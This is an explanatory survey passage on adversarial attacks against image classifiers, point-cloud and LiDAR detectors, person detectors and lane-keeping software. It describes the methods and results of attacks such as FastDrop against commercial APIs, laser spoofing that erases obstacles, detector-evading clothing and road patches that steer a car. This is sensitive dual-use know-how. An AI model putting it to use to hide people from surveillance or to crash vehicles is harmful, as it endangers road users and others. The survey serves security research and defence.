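The ranges cover random deletions of up to 200 points. Even with 600 of the 1,024 points missing at random, PointNet classified more than 80% of the ModelNet40 objects correctly, while deleting the 600 top-scoring points reduced its accuracy almost to zero. Selecting points by gradient also lowered accuracy more than a simpler rule, which deleted the points that supplied the greatest number of PointNet's largest feature values. That rule left accuracies of 80.0% on the digits and 58.1% on ModelNet40.

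Deleting the lowest-scoring points slightly raised accuracy, for instance to 91.4% for PointNet on ModelNet40. But this doesn't help clean up real scans, because the scores are computed from the loss for the correct label, and that label is unknown when a classifier is in use.

The deleted points tend to cluster in one part of the object, such as the base of a lamp. Zheng and colleagues point out that people also misidentify some of the clouds that remain. Those clouds are not adversarial examples in the usual sense, because the network's error is a reasonable interpretation of the points that are left.

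Other attackers have chosen which points to delete without using a gradient. The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on 3D Point Cloud Classification* (2023) describes a search that picks points at random, tests each one and deletes it if this makes a wrong label more likely. *No-Box Attacks on 3D Point Cloud Classification* (2022) uses linear regression on 14 features of the cloud to predict which points are important, without any access to the target network. This is possible because a point's importance depends partly on the shape of the object, not only on the network.

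Defenders of point-cloud classifiers face a similar problem to defenders of image classifiers. *Robust 3D Point Clouds Classification based on Declarative Defenders* (2024) lists random sampling among the known defences, along with diffusion models that purify a damaged cloud. Sampling can discard points that an attacker has added or moved. If the attacker has deleted the most important points, sampling only thins the cloud further, whereas a diffusion model might fill the gap.

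### Rounding away detail

An image file needs a value at every position, so an attacker can't simply delete pixels. AdvDrop, the 2021 attack by Duan and colleagues, removes detail in much the same way as JPEG compression. Their starting point was that people easily recognise a cartoon that has little more than outlines, and they asked whether networks could also cope with losing a little information. The attack works as follows:

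1. Divide the image into small square blocks.
2. Use the discrete cosine transform to describe each block as a sum of wave patterns, from broad to fine, each with a strength.
3. Divide each strength by a rounding step, round the result to a whole number and multiply by the step again. A table holds the steps for the different waves.
4. Convert the strengths back into pixels and give the image to the network.
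5. Backpropagate the loss to the table, change each rounding step in the direction that raises the loss, and keep it within a fixed limit. Then round the original strengths again with the new table.

Suppose a row of four pixels has the strengths 37, −12, 4 and 3, from the broadest wave to the finest. With a rounding step of 10, dividing gives 3.7, −1.2, 0.4 and 0.3. These round to 4, −1, 0 and 0, so the new strengths are 40, −10, 0 and 0. With a step of 30, only the first strength stays nonzero.

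| | Strengths, broad to fine | Pixel values |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 37, −12, 4, 3 | 13, 11, 22, 28 |
| Step of 10 | 40, −10, 0, 0 | 13, 17, 23, 27 |
| Step of 30 | 30, 0, 0, 0 | 15, 15, 15, 15 |

The smaller step removes the dip at the second pixel but keeps the change from dark to light. The larger step turns the row a uniform grey. Rounding can also increase a strength, from 37 to 40 for example, so "dropping information" means leaving fewer distinct values, which doesn't always make the numbers smaller.

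Ordinary rounding would stop the gradient, because a small change in a rounding step usually leaves the rounded result unchanged. Duan and colleagues therefore replaced the rounding staircase with a smooth curve that closely follows it. The attacker then uses the gradient to find which waves the network depends on in this image, and rounds those more coarsely. Plain JPEG compression, by contrast, uses the same table for every block, regardless of how the network responds.

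Duan and colleagues report that existing defences are less effective against AdvDrop's images than against images with added noise. The rounding example suggests why this should be true of JPEG compression. If an attack adds 4 to a strength of 0, compression with a step of 10 rounds it back to 0 and removes the attack. But the same compression can't restore a strength of −12 that AdvDrop has already rounded to 0.

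*Imperceptible Adversarial Attack via Invertible Neural Networks* (2022) describes AdvINN, which both removes features of the original class from an image and adds features from a picture of the target class. It uses an invertible network, whose inputs can be recovered exactly from its outputs. Any detail removed from the original image must therefore appear in another output, so the attack exchanges information between the two pictures.

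### Deleting detail with only the label

AdvDrop requires the network's weights. *A Few Seconds Can Change Everything* (Mou, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) introduced FastDrop, an untargeted attack that needs only the network's top label. FastDrop uses the Fourier transform, which represents an image as waves, each with an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (where its peaks fall). The attack changes only the amplitudes, because the phases carry the structure that people recognise.

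The attack has two stages. In the first, the attacker divides the amplitudes into square rings one value wide, which gives 112 rings for a 224-by-224 image, and sorts them by average amplitude. The weakest rings usually hold the finest detail. The attacker sets the rings to zero from weakest to strongest, converting the result back into an image and checking the label each time, until the label is wrong. Early on, the attacker deletes several rings per query because the weakest ones hold very little information.

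The second stage restores the rings the attacker didn't need to delete. Starting with the last ring deleted, the attacker puts one ring back at a time and leaves it there if the label is still wrong. The attacker goes through the deleted rings twice. If the perturbation is already below a preset size, the attacker skips this stage.

The table uses an invented image whose weakest rings are A, B and C. Deleting each one alone would change the image by an ℓ2 distance of 5, 8 and 9 respectively. The rings are orthogonal, so the squares of these distances add up when several rings are deleted, as they do in SimBA.

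| Query | Rings deleted | ℓ2 size | Label | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 5.0 | correct | delete B too |
| 2 | A, B | 9.4 | correct | delete C too |
| 3 | A, B, C | 13.0 | wrong | start restoring |
| 4 | A, C | 10.3 | wrong | leave B in the image |
| 5 | C | 9.0 | correct | delete A again |

Restoring C first would recreate the image from query 2, which had the correct label, so C stays deleted. The final image lacks A and C. The saving is possible because the rings don't act independently, so deleting a ring that doesn't change the label on its own may matter once another ring is gone.

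The order of deletion makes a large difference. When Mou and colleagues deleted the strongest rings first on ImageNet, the attack took 63.4 queries instead of 13.7, and the median ℓ2 distance rose from about 15 to 165.

The first stage alone fooled ResNet-50 on 98.4% of ImageNet photographs, but VGG-16 on only 85.8% of STL-10 images. Mou and colleagues noticed that a few images kept their labels even after the attack had deleted every ring. This is probably because an image with no amplitudes left is blank, and the network still has to give it a label. STL-10 has only ten classes, so roughly one image in ten would already have that label. With the second stage, the attack succeeded on every image in both tests, which Mou and colleagues attributed to unexplained dependencies among the rings.

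### Is the comparison fair?

Mou and colleagues tuned several label-only attacks to reach roughly the same median ℓ2 distance as FastDrop, then compared how many queries each used. The results here are for ResNet-50 on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. BOA, limited here to 1,000 queries, chooses its next query by fitting a statistical model to earlier answers.

| Attack | Success rate | ℓ2 distance | Average queries |
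|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 100% | 15.1 | 1,245 |
| GeoDA, all waves | 100% | 15.3 | 1,817.7 |
| GeoDA, smaller space | 100% | 15.0 | 453.3 |
| BOA | 67.4% | 20.0 | 359.8 |
| FastDrop | 100% | 15.0 | 13.7 |

Comparing the attacks at a distance of about 15 favours FastDrop. That distance means a typical change of about 10 brightness levels per value, which is large for a label-only attack. HopSkipJump keeps improving long after it reaches that distance, while FastDrop can improve only a little more. When Mou and colleagues added a binary search towards the original image, nine more queries reduced the distance only from 15.0 to 13.4. A typical FastDrop image would count as a failure under BlackboxBench's ℓ2 limit of 3.

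HopSkipJump also did worse in Mou and colleagues' tests than in its developers' tests. On CIFAR-10, Mou and colleagues report a distance of 2.4 after 694 queries, while the developers reported 0.56 after 1,000. Different networks and images may account for some of this gap. On the same dataset, one version of GeoDA reached a distance of 2.7 after 87.2 queries, while FastDrop reached 2.3 after 16.0 queries but failed on 2.5% of images.

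FastDrop still has the advantage when an attacker can make only a few dozen queries and can accept a slightly degraded image, because HopSkipJump needs 100 queries for its first gradient estimate alone. The ratio of 91 to 1 applies to one perturbation size, though, and isn't a general measure of efficiency.

FastDrop did better than HopSkipJump against one defence and worse against another. Against pixel deflection, which moves pixels around at random and then smooths the image, FastDrop succeeded 44.8% of the time, compared with 15.2% for HopSkipJump. Against a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, FastDrop's success rate was 90.1% and HopSkipJump's was 98.5%.

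On an adversarially trained ResNet-50, FastDrop still changed every label, using 43.4 queries, but the median distance rose from 15.0 to 25.1. HopSkipJump used 3,216 queries to reach a distance of 30.8. A 100% success rate is weak evidence about robustness when the attack has no fixed limit on size, so the increase in distance is better evidence that the training helped.

### Baidu and Tencent

Mou and colleagues also attacked two commercial image-recognition services, Baidu's and Tencent's, using only the top label. The success rate was at least 99.9% on all three sets of photographs.

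| Photographs | Baidu: average queries | Baidu: ℓ2 distance | Tencent: average queries | Tencent: ℓ2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 5.1 | 8.6 | 18.5 | 12.2 |
| Flowers-102 | 7.3 | 9.3 | 15.7 | 20.1 |
| STL-10 | 3.7 | 5.0 | 6.7 | 6.5 |

An attack took about seven seconds. To reach similar distances, HopSkipJump took about six minutes and needed 77 times as many queries on average. These results are much stronger than those of earlier tests on commercial services, which had mostly produced single examples or needed thousands of queries per image.

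These attacks are untargeted, and the services have large vocabularies, so several labels may suit the same photograph. If the top two labels are both reasonable and close in score, removing a little detail can swap them without causing a meaningful mistake. Ilyas and colleagues had guarded against this by treating all gun-related labels as one. The very low counts for Baidu may partly reflect such swaps.

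FastDrop's short attacks are also hard to detect. Blacklight, a defence that looks for many similar queries, detected nearly all HopSkipJump and GeoDA attacks before they finished. It detected about 4% of FastDrop attacks on ImageNet, 2% on Flowers-102 and 15% on STL-10.

### Hiding an obstacle from a laser scanner

Attackers can also delete points physically. Many self-driving cars carry LiDAR, a sensor that fires laser pulses and times their echoes to build a point cloud of the surroundings. An attacker with a laser can interfere with the echoes so that points are missing from the scan before any network receives it.

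*Object Removal Attacks on LiDAR-based 3D Object Detectors* (2021) proposed moving points instead of erasing them. The attacker uses fake echoes to make points on an object appear outside the box that a detector would draw around it. They can place at most 200 points, within an angle of 10 degrees.

In *You Can't See Me*, Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues (2022) erased lidar points by exploiting two ordinary features of the sensor. When several echoes return from the same direction, the sensor normally keeps the strongest. It also discards any point that seems too close, since this is probably a reflection from the car or a drop of rain. The Velodyne VLP-16 they attacked has a built-in threshold of 40 centimetres, and driving software may set a larger one. The attacker sends a strong fake echo that appears to come from within that distance. The sensor keeps this echo instead of the real one,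 then discards it for being too close.

Timing is the difficult part. Light takes about 67 nanoseconds to reach an obstacle 10 metres away and return, but an echo from within 40 centimetres returns in less than 2.7 nanoseconds. An attacker several metres away can't wait for a pulse and reply in time. Cao and colleagues therefore used a light detector to find the sensor's place in its cycle and fired in time with its next pulses. This works on the VLP-16 because its firing pattern is regular and public.

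The attacker doesn't rank the points by importance or need to know anything about the car's neural network. Zheng and colleagues found that deleting a fifth of an object's points at random did little harm, but a laser can remove every point in a sector. Indoors, at a distance of 2.5 metres, Cao and colleagues reliably erased a sector 45 degrees wide, or about 3,600 points.

They estimated the effect on detectors by deleting sectors from recorded street scans containing 100 pedestrians and 100 vehicles. Removing every point took a sector of up to 8 degrees for a pedestrian and 24 degrees for a vehicle, but detectors failed with narrower sectors. PointPillars, a widely used detector, stopped detecting pedestrians at 2 degrees and vehicles at 6.

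Adding a camera didn't solve the problem. With a 4-degree gap, three systems that combine camera and LiDAR data each detected only 4% of the pedestrians, compared with 63–80% before the attack. In one of them, part of the Autoware driving software, the camera's box and the LiDAR's box must overlap by at least half before the system confirms an obstacle. If the LiDAR box is missing, the system doesn't confirm the pedestrian, even when the camera has detected them correctly.

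In outdoor tests, the laser removed points at up to 10 metres, though fewer as the distance grew. In one test, a pedestrian crossing 4 metres in front of a parked car disappeared completely from the scan. In another, a car drove at only about 5 kilometres an hour towards a traffic cone 5 metres away, while a camera-guided mount aimed the laser from the roadside. The attack removed at least 90% of the cone's points in 92.7% of cases, and all of them in 83.6%.

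Cao and colleagues proposed detecting these attacks by looking for the gap that an erased sector leaves in a scan. Their check raises an alarm when a scan has no points across an angle of more than one degree. It caught every attack in their recordings and raised false alarms on 0.02% of ordinary street scans.

### Newer sensors and faster lasers

The VLP-16 is an early-generation sensor. In *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023) measured attacks on nine old and new sensor models. Many newer sensors randomly vary the timing of their pulses, mainly to keep nearby sensors from interfering with one another. An attacker then can't predict the next pulse, so the method of Cao and colleagues no longer works.

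Sato and colleagues found that they could also remove objects by firing pulses at a high frequency, without matching the sensor's timing. While the sensor is waiting for an echo, enough of these pulses arrive to replace the real measurements with wrong ones, so the points no longer appear on the object. The attack could remove more than 5,000 points from a 10-by-10-metre area, enough to hide five cars.

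Some sensors also use pulse fingerprinting, which accepts an echo only if it matches the pulse they sent. Manufacturers don't publish the details, but the fingerprint is probably the interval between two pulses in quick succession. The attacker's pulses rarely have the right interval, so fingerprinting greatly weakened the high-frequency attack. Firing faster would produce more accidental matches but would also overheat the laser.

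Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, got around this by firing the laser only while the sensor was scanning the target and letting it cool in between. This let the same laser fire more than 25 times as fast. On three commercial sensors, the attack removed at least 96% of the points in an area 20 degrees wide and 16 degrees high. A more elaborate fingerprint might stop it, but Sato and colleagues note that the extra pulses would need more laser power, which could shorten the sensor's range or harm people's eyes.

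They also tested the attacks at road speeds. An infrared camera located the sensor by detecting its laser light, and a motor kept the attacking laser pointed at it from 110 metres away. With the car travelling at 60 kilometres an hour, the earlier high-frequency attack worked at least 96% of the time until the car was 20 metres away, roughly its braking distance. The newer attack worked every time until the car was 40 metres away. In a separate test, a car running Autoware failed to detect a mock parked car and drove into it. The conditions still favoured the attackers, since the road was straight and flat and they knew the height of the sensor.

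Electromagnetic interference can also remove points. *PhantomLiDAR* (2024) reports tests of it on five commercial sensors. The attack doesn't need precise aiming, but it hid an object from 5 metres away, a much shorter range than the laser attack achieved.

### Can better detectors fill the gap?

Most of these experiments used older detectors. In *ATLAS*, Zhang, Panse and colleagues (2026) simulated the removal attack on nine newer ones, using recordings from Waymo's self-driving cars and the removal rates that Sato and colleagues had measured. An attack on a 20-degree sector removes every point in it, while a 60-degree attack removes only about 90%, because the attacker has to spread the laser over a wider angle. The table shows how often four of the detectors missed the target when the attack was active.

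| Detector | Scans used at once | Missed, 20-degree attack | Missed, 60-degree attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | 1 | 100% | 77% |
| LoGoNet, with cameras | 1 | 100% | 68% |
| CenterPoint, several scans | 4 | 94% | 59% |
| PTT | 32 | 99% | 50% |

A box that overlaps the target too loosely also counts as a miss, so some of these detectors may have detected an obstacle but got its position or size wrong. Even so, the columns show that better detectors can often recover the object when a tenth of the points survive, but that neither cameras nor earlier scans help much when none do.

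The detectors that use several scans rely heavily on the newest one. In a 40-degree attack, the four-scan version of CenterPoint missed the target about 47% of the time as soon as the attack began, although the three earlier scans still showed it clearly. The miss rate rose to about 90% once the attack had affected all four scans, then fell to about 15% with the first clean scan.

Zhang and colleagues gave a detector called PHiM an early memory of which parts of the scene had been occupied, so that it could compare each new scan with the expected scene. The memory reduced the share of missed targets from 86.8% to 82.3% in the 60-degree attack, but in the 20-degree attack PHiM missed 99.9% of targets with or without it. In most of the injection tests, the memory also made PHiM more likely to accept fake objects.

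## 2019–2026: road signs, clothing, light and lenses

By the end of 2018, printed patterns could make a detector miss a stop sign. Stop signs suit an attacker because they all look alike and the pattern always sits in the same place. From 2019, attackers took on harder targets: people, who vary far more, and the car software that judges where the lane runs and how far away things are. They also looked for ways to attack without touching the object, using light or the camera's lens.

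### Hiding, relabelling and inventing

An attack on a classifier can only change the label. A detector outputs a list of boxes, so an attacker can also remove an object from the list or add one that isn't there.

YOLOv2 gives each possible box an objectness score, which estimates how likely the box is to contain any object, and a score for each class. In the invented example below, the system reports a box if its objectness multiplied by its highest class score is above 0.4.

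| Box | Objectness | "Person" | "Teddy bear" | Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person, no attack | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.01 | person, 0.86 |
| Person, hidden | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.01 | nothing |
| Person, relabelled | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.90 | teddy bear, 0.81 |
| Empty floor, invented person | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.01 | person, 0.72 |

Hiding a person from a detector and relabelling them as something else both defeat an alarm that responds only to people, but a car that brakes for any obstacle would still brake for a person labelled as a teddy bear. To make a detector report an object that isn't there, the attacker needs to raise only one bounding box's score above the detection threshold, while hiding a real object means pushing the score of every box around it below the threshold.

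The pattern can also work without touching the object. *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (2023), a survey, describes a patch that an attacker can place anywhere in an image to make a detector miss every object in the image. Such patches cut YOLO's mean average precision, a combined measure of missed and false detections, from 65.70% to 0.02%.

### A patch that hides a person

Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, designed a patch about 40 centimetres square for a person to hold in front of their body. They ran YOLOv2 on photographs of pedestrians, pasted the patch at a fixed position in each box that it drew around a person, and ran the detector again. Backpropagation then told them how to change the patch to minimise

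$$L = \alpha L_{nps} + \beta L_{tv} + L_{obj}$$

The first two terms favour printable colours and smooth patterns, as in the spectacle attack. The third is the highest objectness score left in the image. To prepare the patch for a real camera, they randomly rotated it by up to 20 degrees, resized it, added noise and varied its brightness and contrast. The detector supplies the bounding boxes, so nobody has to label the photographs by hand, and an attacker could use footage from the building they want to enter.

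Thys and colleagues also tried lowering either the "person" score or the product of that score and objectness, instead of objectness alone. They tested all three versions of the patch by pasting them into new photographs.

| Patch | People still detected |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Random noise | 87.14% |
| Lowers the "person" score | 77.58% |
| Lowers the product of both scores | 39.31% |
| Lowers objectness | 26.46% |

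The first figure is 100% by definition, because the detector's own boxes served as the correct answers. Lowering only the "person" score tended to make the detector classify the person as some other object. One patch that lowered the product came to look like a teddy bear, and the detector classified it as one.

The attacker needs the detector's weights but controls only the patch. The patch's position matters, since most failures in the photographs occurred when it was off-centre. Thys and colleagues filmed a printed copy and found that it worked "quite well", but they gave no success rate. The patch did not transfer well to Faster R-CNN, a different type of detector. A site that also ran a second type of detector would probably still have caught the intruder, though running two networks takes more computation.

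### Clothing for a raised camera

Later attackers printed such patterns on clothes, mostly for cameras at eye level. Surveillance cameras usually look down from a pole or ceiling, and they record video, so a person who is hidden in one frame may reappear in the next. Huang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *AdvSerial*, designed a pattern for these conditions. They wrapped it around a 3D model of a clothed person, animated the model and rendered it from many camera positions. Along with single images, they used runs of eight consecutive frames, for which they minimised

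$$L_{serial} = 1 - \frac{\sum_t w_t S_t}{\sum_t w_t}, \qquad w_t = \alpha^{T-t}\Big(1 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{t-1}\prod_{j=i}^{t-1} S_j\Big)$$

$S_t$ is close to one if the pattern hides the person in frame $t$ and close to zero if it doesn't. When every $S$ is exactly zero or one, the sum in the brackets is the number of consecutive frames just before frame $t$ in which the pattern hid the person. A detection that ends a long streak therefore raises the loss more than an early one. With four frames and both constants set to one, a single detection in the first frame gives weights of 1, 1, 2 and 3 and a loss of 1/7, or about 0.14, compared with weights of 1, 2, 3 and 4 and a loss of 4/10, or 0.4, for a single detection in the last frame.

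Huang and colleagues printed the pattern on real clothes and filmed people wearing them from a height of 3 metres indoors and 5 metres outdoors. The table shows how often YOLOv5n, a small detector whose weights they had used to design the pattern, still detected the wearer. YOLOv5n detected people in ordinary clothes 100% of the time for every activity. AdvReal is an earlier clothing attack that simulated folds and lighting but not continuous movement.

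| Activity | AdvReal | AdvSerial |
|---|---|---|
| Sneaking | 12.48% | 7.54% |
| Standing | 14.36% | 8.73% |
| Running | 41.76% | 15.82% |
| Turning around | 23.41% | 17.58% |
| Swinging the arms | 52.18% | 29.27% |
| Walking | 57.35% | 35.63% |

Walking, the most common way to pass a camera, was the hardest to hide. The camera recorded 25 frames a second, so a detection rate of 35.63% still means about nine detections a second, enough to set off an alarm that needs only one.

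A system that follows people through a video is easier to disrupt, because it has to link one detection to the next. At a simulated junction, the clothing raised the longest run of lost frames from 10 to 74 for DeepSORT and from 8 to 47 for ByteTrack, two trackers that rely on a detector. It barely affected SiamRPN++, which searches each frame for a stored picture of its target. Such a tracker is a possible defence, but something else has to pick out the person first.

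It is uncertain how well the pattern works against detectors other than the one it was designed for. In one comparison, clothing designed on YOLOv2 had a 79.24% success rate against Faster R-CNN, but in another, patterns designed on any of three YOLO models reached at most 29.90%. YOLOv12n, a 2025 detector, still had a detection rate of 92.38% against a YOLOv2 pattern. The viewing direction also matters. In the simulator, the attack worked at least 95% of the time from behind, but with real clothes, success against YOLOv2 and YOLOv3 fell almost to zero in a few rear views.

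Defenders can search images for the patches themselves. NapGuard, a program that does this, flagged 378 of 525 real photographs of an earlier patch called T-SEA, but only one of 525 for AdvSerial. Repeating a pattern across clothing normally leaves sharp seams that reveal it. Huang and colleagues had routed the seams through parts of the pattern the detector was least sensitive to.

They also tested Sparse4D-v3, a 3D detector that combines information over time. It missed 36.01% of its targets with no attack, 64.61% with an older T-shirt pattern and 65.84% with AdvSerial. AdvSerial's training on consecutive frames therefore contributed little in that test.

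### Bending a lane

Lane-centring software finds the lines on the road, plans a path between them and steers along it. Its output is a path rather than a label, so an attacker has to change the path's shape. *Dirty Road Can Attack* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2020) did this with a large road patch that looked like a dirty repair. The attack targeted OpenPilot, open-source driving software that owners can install in many ordinary cars.

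Fooling one frame achieves almost nothing. The software limits how fast the wheel can turn, so at 45 miles an hour a single bad frame moves the car sideways by at most 0.3 millimetres. The patch has to work in frame after frame, and as the car drifts, the camera's view of the patch changes. Sato and colleagues dealt with this by simulating the drift while they designed the patch:

1. Drive along the road once and record the camera's frames.
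2. Convert a frame to a view from above, paste in the patch and convert it back.
3. Run the driving software on the frame to get its steering decision.
4. Calculate where that steering would take the car, and shift and rotate the next frame to match.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for the whole recording, then use the gradients from all the frames to improve the patch.

The steering calculation has no usable gradient, so they worked on the planned path instead. To pull the car left, they looked for the patch $P$ that maximises

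$$\sum_{t}\sum_{d} \rho_t'(d)$$

Here $\rho_t'(d)$ is the slope of the planned path at point $d$ in frame $t$, so a larger sum means the path bends further left. A penalty kept the marks faint. The marks could only be grey, had to stay darker than the lane lines, and could cover only half of the patch. Where the patch covered real lane lines, Sato and colleagues redrew the lines on top.

An attack counted as successful if the car left its lane within 2.5 seconds, an average driver's reaction time. The 80 tests used recordings of 40 real drives, with one attempt to push the car left and one to push it right on each. The patch, 5.4 metres wide and 24 to 36 metres long, succeeded in at least 97.5% of tests, in about 0.9 seconds on average. The next table compares its success rates at different lengths with those of two simpler attacks. One used expectation over transformation, which averages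 over random views but ignores how the attack steers the car. The other painted a false lane line.

| Length | Simulated drift | Random views | False line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 m | 66.25% | 0% | 2.5% |
| 18 m | 82.5% | 8.75% | 13.75% |
| 24 m | 90.75% | 21.25% | 31.25% |
| 36 m | 100% | 50% | 53.75% |

All these numbers come from patches added digitally to recorded drives. Sato and colleagues tested a printed patch indoors, on a one-twelfth-scale paper road in front of OpenPilot's real camera. The patch made the software steer 24.5 degrees left, close to the planned 23.4, and it kept working under 12 light levels from dusk to an overcast midday. In a driving simulator, a 70-metre patch caused a collision in every run. They did not lay a full-size patch on a road, and when they used a real car, they fed the false lane directly into its software.

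The attacker needs a copy of the software, basic measurements of the car and a recording of the road. They must also lay a patch many metres long in a traffic lane without anyone stopping them. Splitting the patch into eight adhesive pieces, which two people could lay in 5 to 10 seconds each, still gave a success rate of 93.8%.

Sato and colleagues tried five simple image filters as defenses, including JPEG compression, blurring and added noise. At settings that did not harm normal driving, the attack still worked at least 99% of the time, and stronger settings made the car leave its lane even without an attack. Checking the detected lines against a detailed map might work better, but it requires surveying every road and keeping the map up to date. A laser scanner could also find lane markings, but it cost at least $4,000 per car in 2020.

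### Painting a car on the road

The road can also carry an object that isn't there. Shuvo and Hossain (2025), in *PHANTOM*, used anamorphic art, in which a stretched picture on the ground looks like a solid object from one viewpoint. For a camera at height $H$, a picture whose near edge is at distance $d$ and an illusion of height $h$ and width $w$, the picture must have a length $L_g$ and a far edge of width $w_{far}$:

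$$L_g = \frac{d\,h}{H-h}, \qquad w_{far} = \frac{w\,H}{H-h}$$

Suppose the camera is 1.5 metres above the road and 8 metres from the near end of the picture. To show an object 1 metre tall and 1.8 metres wide, the picture must be 16 metres long and 5.4 metres wide at the far end, which is wider than a standard lane. For an object 1.4 metres tall, closer to the height of a real car, it would have to be 112 metres long and 27 metres wide. No picture on a flat road can show an object as tall as the camera, so the attack suits low objects or high cameras.

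Shuvo and Hossain designed illusions for the road from photographs of cars, searching for the distance, width and height that most affected YOLOv2. They then tested the illusions on four other detectors in CARLA, a driving simulator. The attacker therefore needs no access to the target's model, but must know the camera's height and be able to paint or stick a large picture on the road. At speeds of 20 to 50 miles an hour, the illusion began to work within 10 metres of the car and fooled the detector in every frame by 7 metres. Rain weakened the effect. Faster R-CNN was the easiest detector to fool and RetinaNet the hardest.

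At 30 to 40 miles an hour, a car that first detects the phantom at 8 metres reaches it in about half a second. The likely harm is sudden braking in front of other traffic. Shuvo and Hossain also simulated cars that warn one another by radio, and found that the false emergency messages delayed other safety updates.

Unlike most adversarial examples, this attack causes the detector to make a reasonable mistake. The picture looks like a car from the camera's position, and a person at the same height would probably see one too. LiDAR or radar could show that the road is flat, but would add hardware and calibration costs. Shuvo and Hossain discuss such defences without testing them, and all their results come from simulators.

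### A laser pointer

Stickers and paint require access to the sign or road, and they stay there for others to find. In the Adversarial Laser Beam attack, or AdvLB, Duan and colleagues used a beam of light that the attacker can switch on just before the camera takes its picture. They described a beam by its wavelength (its colour), angle, position, width and intensity. They fixed the intensity and searched over the rest:

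1. Start with a random beam and add it to a photograph of the target.
2. Choose one property at random and change it by a random step, in one direction and then, if that fails, the other.
3. Keep the change if the network's confidence in the correct class falls.
4. Stop when the label changes. After a set number of steps without success, start again with a new random beam.

The search is much like SimBA, but each step changes a property of the beam instead of a pixel or wave pattern. The attacker needs only confidence scores. Restarts matter because a greedy search can get stuck. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs that ResNet-50 classified correctly, success rose from 72.8% with one start to 95.1% with 200. The attack used 834 queries on average.

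The search may matter less than one would think from these numbers. A fixed yellow beam, with no search, had a success rate of 58.93% on 1,000 randomly chosen photographs. The network may have misclassified some of these even without the beam, but a bright stripe clearly causes many of the errors without any search. The wrong label was often an object of the beam's colour. With a yellow beam, for instance, the network classified a king snake as corn.

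Duan and colleagues then used 5-milliwatt laser pointers and a phone camera. Indoors, against a black background, the attack worked every time on a banana, a conch shell and a stop sign. Outdoors, it worked on a stop sign 77.43% of the time. To allow for poor aim, they ran the search on rotated, shifted and noisy copies of the photograph, which gave a range of usable angles. They acknowledge that the attack is limited when things are moving. It also works best at night, because the beam must stand out from its surroundings.

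To defend against the attack, Duan and colleagues trained a network with random beams added to half of its images. The attack's success rate fell, but only to 77.2%, and the average number of queries rose to 2,576. Accuracy on ordinary photographs rose slightly, from 78.19% to 78.40%. The training doesn't cover other kinds of light.

### A shadow and an invisible laser

A shadow is less conspicuous than a laser stripe. In *Shadows can be Dangerous*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2022) searched for a triangular shadow that makes a classifier misread a road sign. The search chooses six numbers, the coordinates of the triangle's corners. Inside the triangle, the attack multiplies each pixel's lightness by a constant $k$ and leaves the colour unchanged. In a sample of photographs, real shadows had an average $k$ of 0.43.

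Moving a corner of the triangle slightly may not change which pixels are inside it, which makes gradient estimates unreliable. Zhong and colleagues therefore used particle swarm optimisation, the method used in the spectacle attack on Face++. They attacked the same two types of small sign classifier that Eykholt and colleagues had attacked with stickers, and excluded photographs that were already dark.

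| Shadow | American signs: success | Average queries | German signs: success | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark, $k = 0.20$ | 100% | 26.6 | 97.37% | 98.3 |
| Average, $k = 0.43$ | 98.23% | 91.2 | 90.47% | 126.8 |
| Faint, $k = 0.70$ | 72.71% | 293.4 | 66.73% | 343.4 |

These shadows were simulated on image files. For real signs, Zhong and colleagues averaged over changes in view, blur, brightness and $k$. They then searched again for a shadow that gave the same wrong label in every view, because a car could use voting to reject labels that keep changing. When they cast the shadow on a real sign and moved a camera towards it, the classifier was wrong more than 95% of the time.

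The attacker needs confidence scores and a way to hold a suitable shape between the light and the sign. Outdoors, the sun's movement limits how long the shape works in one position, and clouds may remove the shadow. A defender could remove shadows with existing software before classifying a sign, but this adds computation to every frame.

Other attackers use reflections. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (He, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) lists a 2023 attack that uses ordinary reflected light and a 2024 attack that bounces an infrared laser off a traffic sign. People can't see infrared light, but many camera sensors respond to it, so a driver might see a normal sign while the car's camera records a bright mark. The attacker must be present and keep the laser on the sign, but doesn't need to touch the sign or the car. The obvious defence is a filter that blocks infrared light, but it adds a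 part to each camera and would be a poor choice for cameras that rely on infrared at night.

### Scratches on the lens

An attacker who can reach the camera doesn't need to change the scene. Earlier lens attacks used translucent stickers or an extra piece of glass, which alter every picture and look suspicious on inspection. A later attack by He and colleagues used two small scratches on the lens or its protective cover. The scratches have almost no effect until a bright point of light, such as a headlight, shines through them and produces a streak.

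The streak's position depends on both the scratch and the light. Suppose a scratch corresponds to a horizontal line in the image at a height of 500 pixels, and another car's headlight appears at (800, 540). The streak runs along the line and is centred at (800, 500), the line's nearest point to the headlight. If the other car moves, the streak moves with it.

He and colleagues attacked software that estimates distance from a single camera. They searched for the angle and position of each scratch, four numbers in all, that would make a car seem closer or farther away on average over a series of frames. The search needed only 100 evaluations per series and used a model's outputs, not its gradients.

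In recorded street scenes with simulated streaks, the attack made cars appear up to 32% closer or 36% farther away. Random scratches shifted the average estimate by less than 8%. Scratches designed on one set of scenes kept between 24% and 92% of their effect on new scenes and vehicles seen from similar positions. The attack had less effect on networks that detect cars and estimate their 3D position, causing shifts of at most 8.5%.

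For a physical test, they mounted two cameras one above the other on a tripod next to a car park, one with a clean cover and one with a scratched cover, and drove a car towards them. The effect was strongest at about 20 metres. In the daytime, one network estimated the car's distance as about 26 metres from the scratched camera's images and 20 metres from the clean camera's. With the car's lights off at night, the average estimates changed by less than 2%. Adding a second lens does not necessarily prevent such errors. When He and colleagues scratched one side of a stereo camera, it measured the distance to a surface as 2 metres instead of 21.

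The attacker needs access to the camera once, its approximate specifications and a similar model to test on. After that, other people's headlights produce the streak. But the tests used scratches directly in front of the lens. Many cars have their cameras behind the windscreen, where the distance and curvature of the glass could change the streak, and He and colleagues have not tested that arrangement.

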